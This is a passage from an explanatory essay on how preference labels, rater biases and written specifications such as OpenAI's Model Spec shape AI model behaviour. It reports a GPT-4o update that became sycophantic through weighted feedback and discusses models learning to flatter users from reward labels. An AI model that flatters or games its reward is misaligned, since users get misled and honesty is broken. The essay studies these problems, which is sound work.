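That limit matters more if quick and careful raters make similar mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.9 and the differences between answers follow bell curves, the answer that looks better at a glance would be the worse one in about 75 percent of the pairs that careful raters score as ties. Polish still sways careful raters a little, so when they rate a polished answer only equal to a plain one, the polish has probably raised its score. Calling the pair a tie is better than rewarding the polish, but the ideal label would favour the plain answer.

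### Putting the standard in writing

Developers can also state some standards directly instead of inferring them from labels. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, introduced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

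The new version treats style and honesty differently. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described default style guidance, such as neat bullet points and a warm tone. The October update retired most of the detailed style guidance, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Honesty, however, includes being truthful about uncertainty, which also limits how confident the model should sound. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it predicts they want to hear it.

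A user's taste can determine the length of an answer about boiling eggs, but not the boiling time it gives. This helps with honesty, which preference labels teach poorly when raters overlook confident errors. A developer who has written down that answers must be accurate can check them against a reference book instead of relying on raters to notice errors.

Adapting to each user's remaining differences in taste is difficult because a short history provides little information about a person. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each. Chen and colleagues found that information about an individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11. Concrete requests were more useful. The ratings of people who had asked for brevity depended less on length, even when they had made the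 request in an earlier conversation.

OpenAI's rules for context are cautious, which fits these results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, someone who once wanted a one-sentence answer about eggs may want a full page about a mortgage. Under the same rules, preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

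OpenAI also has to train its models to follow its written specification. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully do so. In an earlier evaluation by OpenAI, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Feedback can pull a model away from the specification. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the specification. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals. A model trained on labels that reward flattery may flatter users even if its developer has written a rule against it.

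### Whose approval counts?

The user's own reflection can't always settle which components to keep. Someone who wants help with a fraud may think it over for a month and still want it, while the intended victim would want the model to refuse. A developer who counts only the user's approval will therefore reach a different conclusion about refusals from one who also counts the victim's.

A model that acts on its guess about what a user would want on reflection may overrule the user, even when no one else is affected. The new Model Spec, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is meant to avoid both this and the pursuit of "immediate approval". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This is a sensible compromise for a conversation,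 because the user can reply. A reward model scores an answer with no one to consult, so its developer has to decide in advance how much predicted regret should count.

OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which other companies and users can direct its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) links the Spec to the aim of making AI that more people can understand and help shape, and Constantin reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new version. Critics can at least argue with a published text, which they can't do with reward-model weights. Mowshowitz objects that the update treated "love humanity" and kindness as style guidance and removed them, when he thinks they are more than style. A developer who plans to use prompt-free likings "only for style" will face the same objection.

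*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on those standards, rather than just being consulted. This would give the fraud victim a say, which preference labels don't. It would also require someone to decide who the stakeholders are and what happens when they fail to agree.

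Cleaning up the preference data, for instance by discarding choices that people made under the influence of a bias or an addiction, does not avoid these questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that such corrections depend on normative ideas from outside the preferences. The data may show that a friendly tone changed a choice, but someone has to decide whether that change counts as a bias.

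### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Supporters of the prompt rule claim that preferences that don't depend on the prompt are easier to exploit. Researchers could test this by building one reward model that favours bold type regardless of the prompt and another that favours agreement with the user by the same margin, then training a language model on each and comparing how much worse its answers become. If rewarding agreement did as much damage as rewarding bold type, the main argument for the prompt rule would be much weaker.

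Other factual questions need human participants. Researchers could adapt the driving study by telling some raters that a model can't look anything up, then seeing whether they still prefer its confident answers. They could also ask the same people to judge the same answers a month later, or check whether the answers people liked at first had helped them by then. The differences between the influence, stability and endorsement rules would matter less in practice if most preferences passed all three.

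Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose people choose the egg answer with the friendly closing line because they enjoy the line. They make the same choice every month and stand by it after learning what swayed them, but the line doesn't help them cook better eggs. A developer who cares about influence, stability or reflective approval would keep the line, while one who cares about fit to the prompt or about results would drop it. Their disagreement is about values, namely whether a small pleasure with no further use should count. Other questions of value include whether a kind lie can be acceptable and how much a victim's interests should limit what a user receives.

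Arguments about length usually mix the question of what raters respond to with the question of what the model should do. One developer may defend a reward for long answers because they believe raters want the extra coverage, while another opposes it because they believe raters just like the look of a long answer. Both may want the model to give complete answers without padding, and they could use counterfactual pairs to find out which belief is right.
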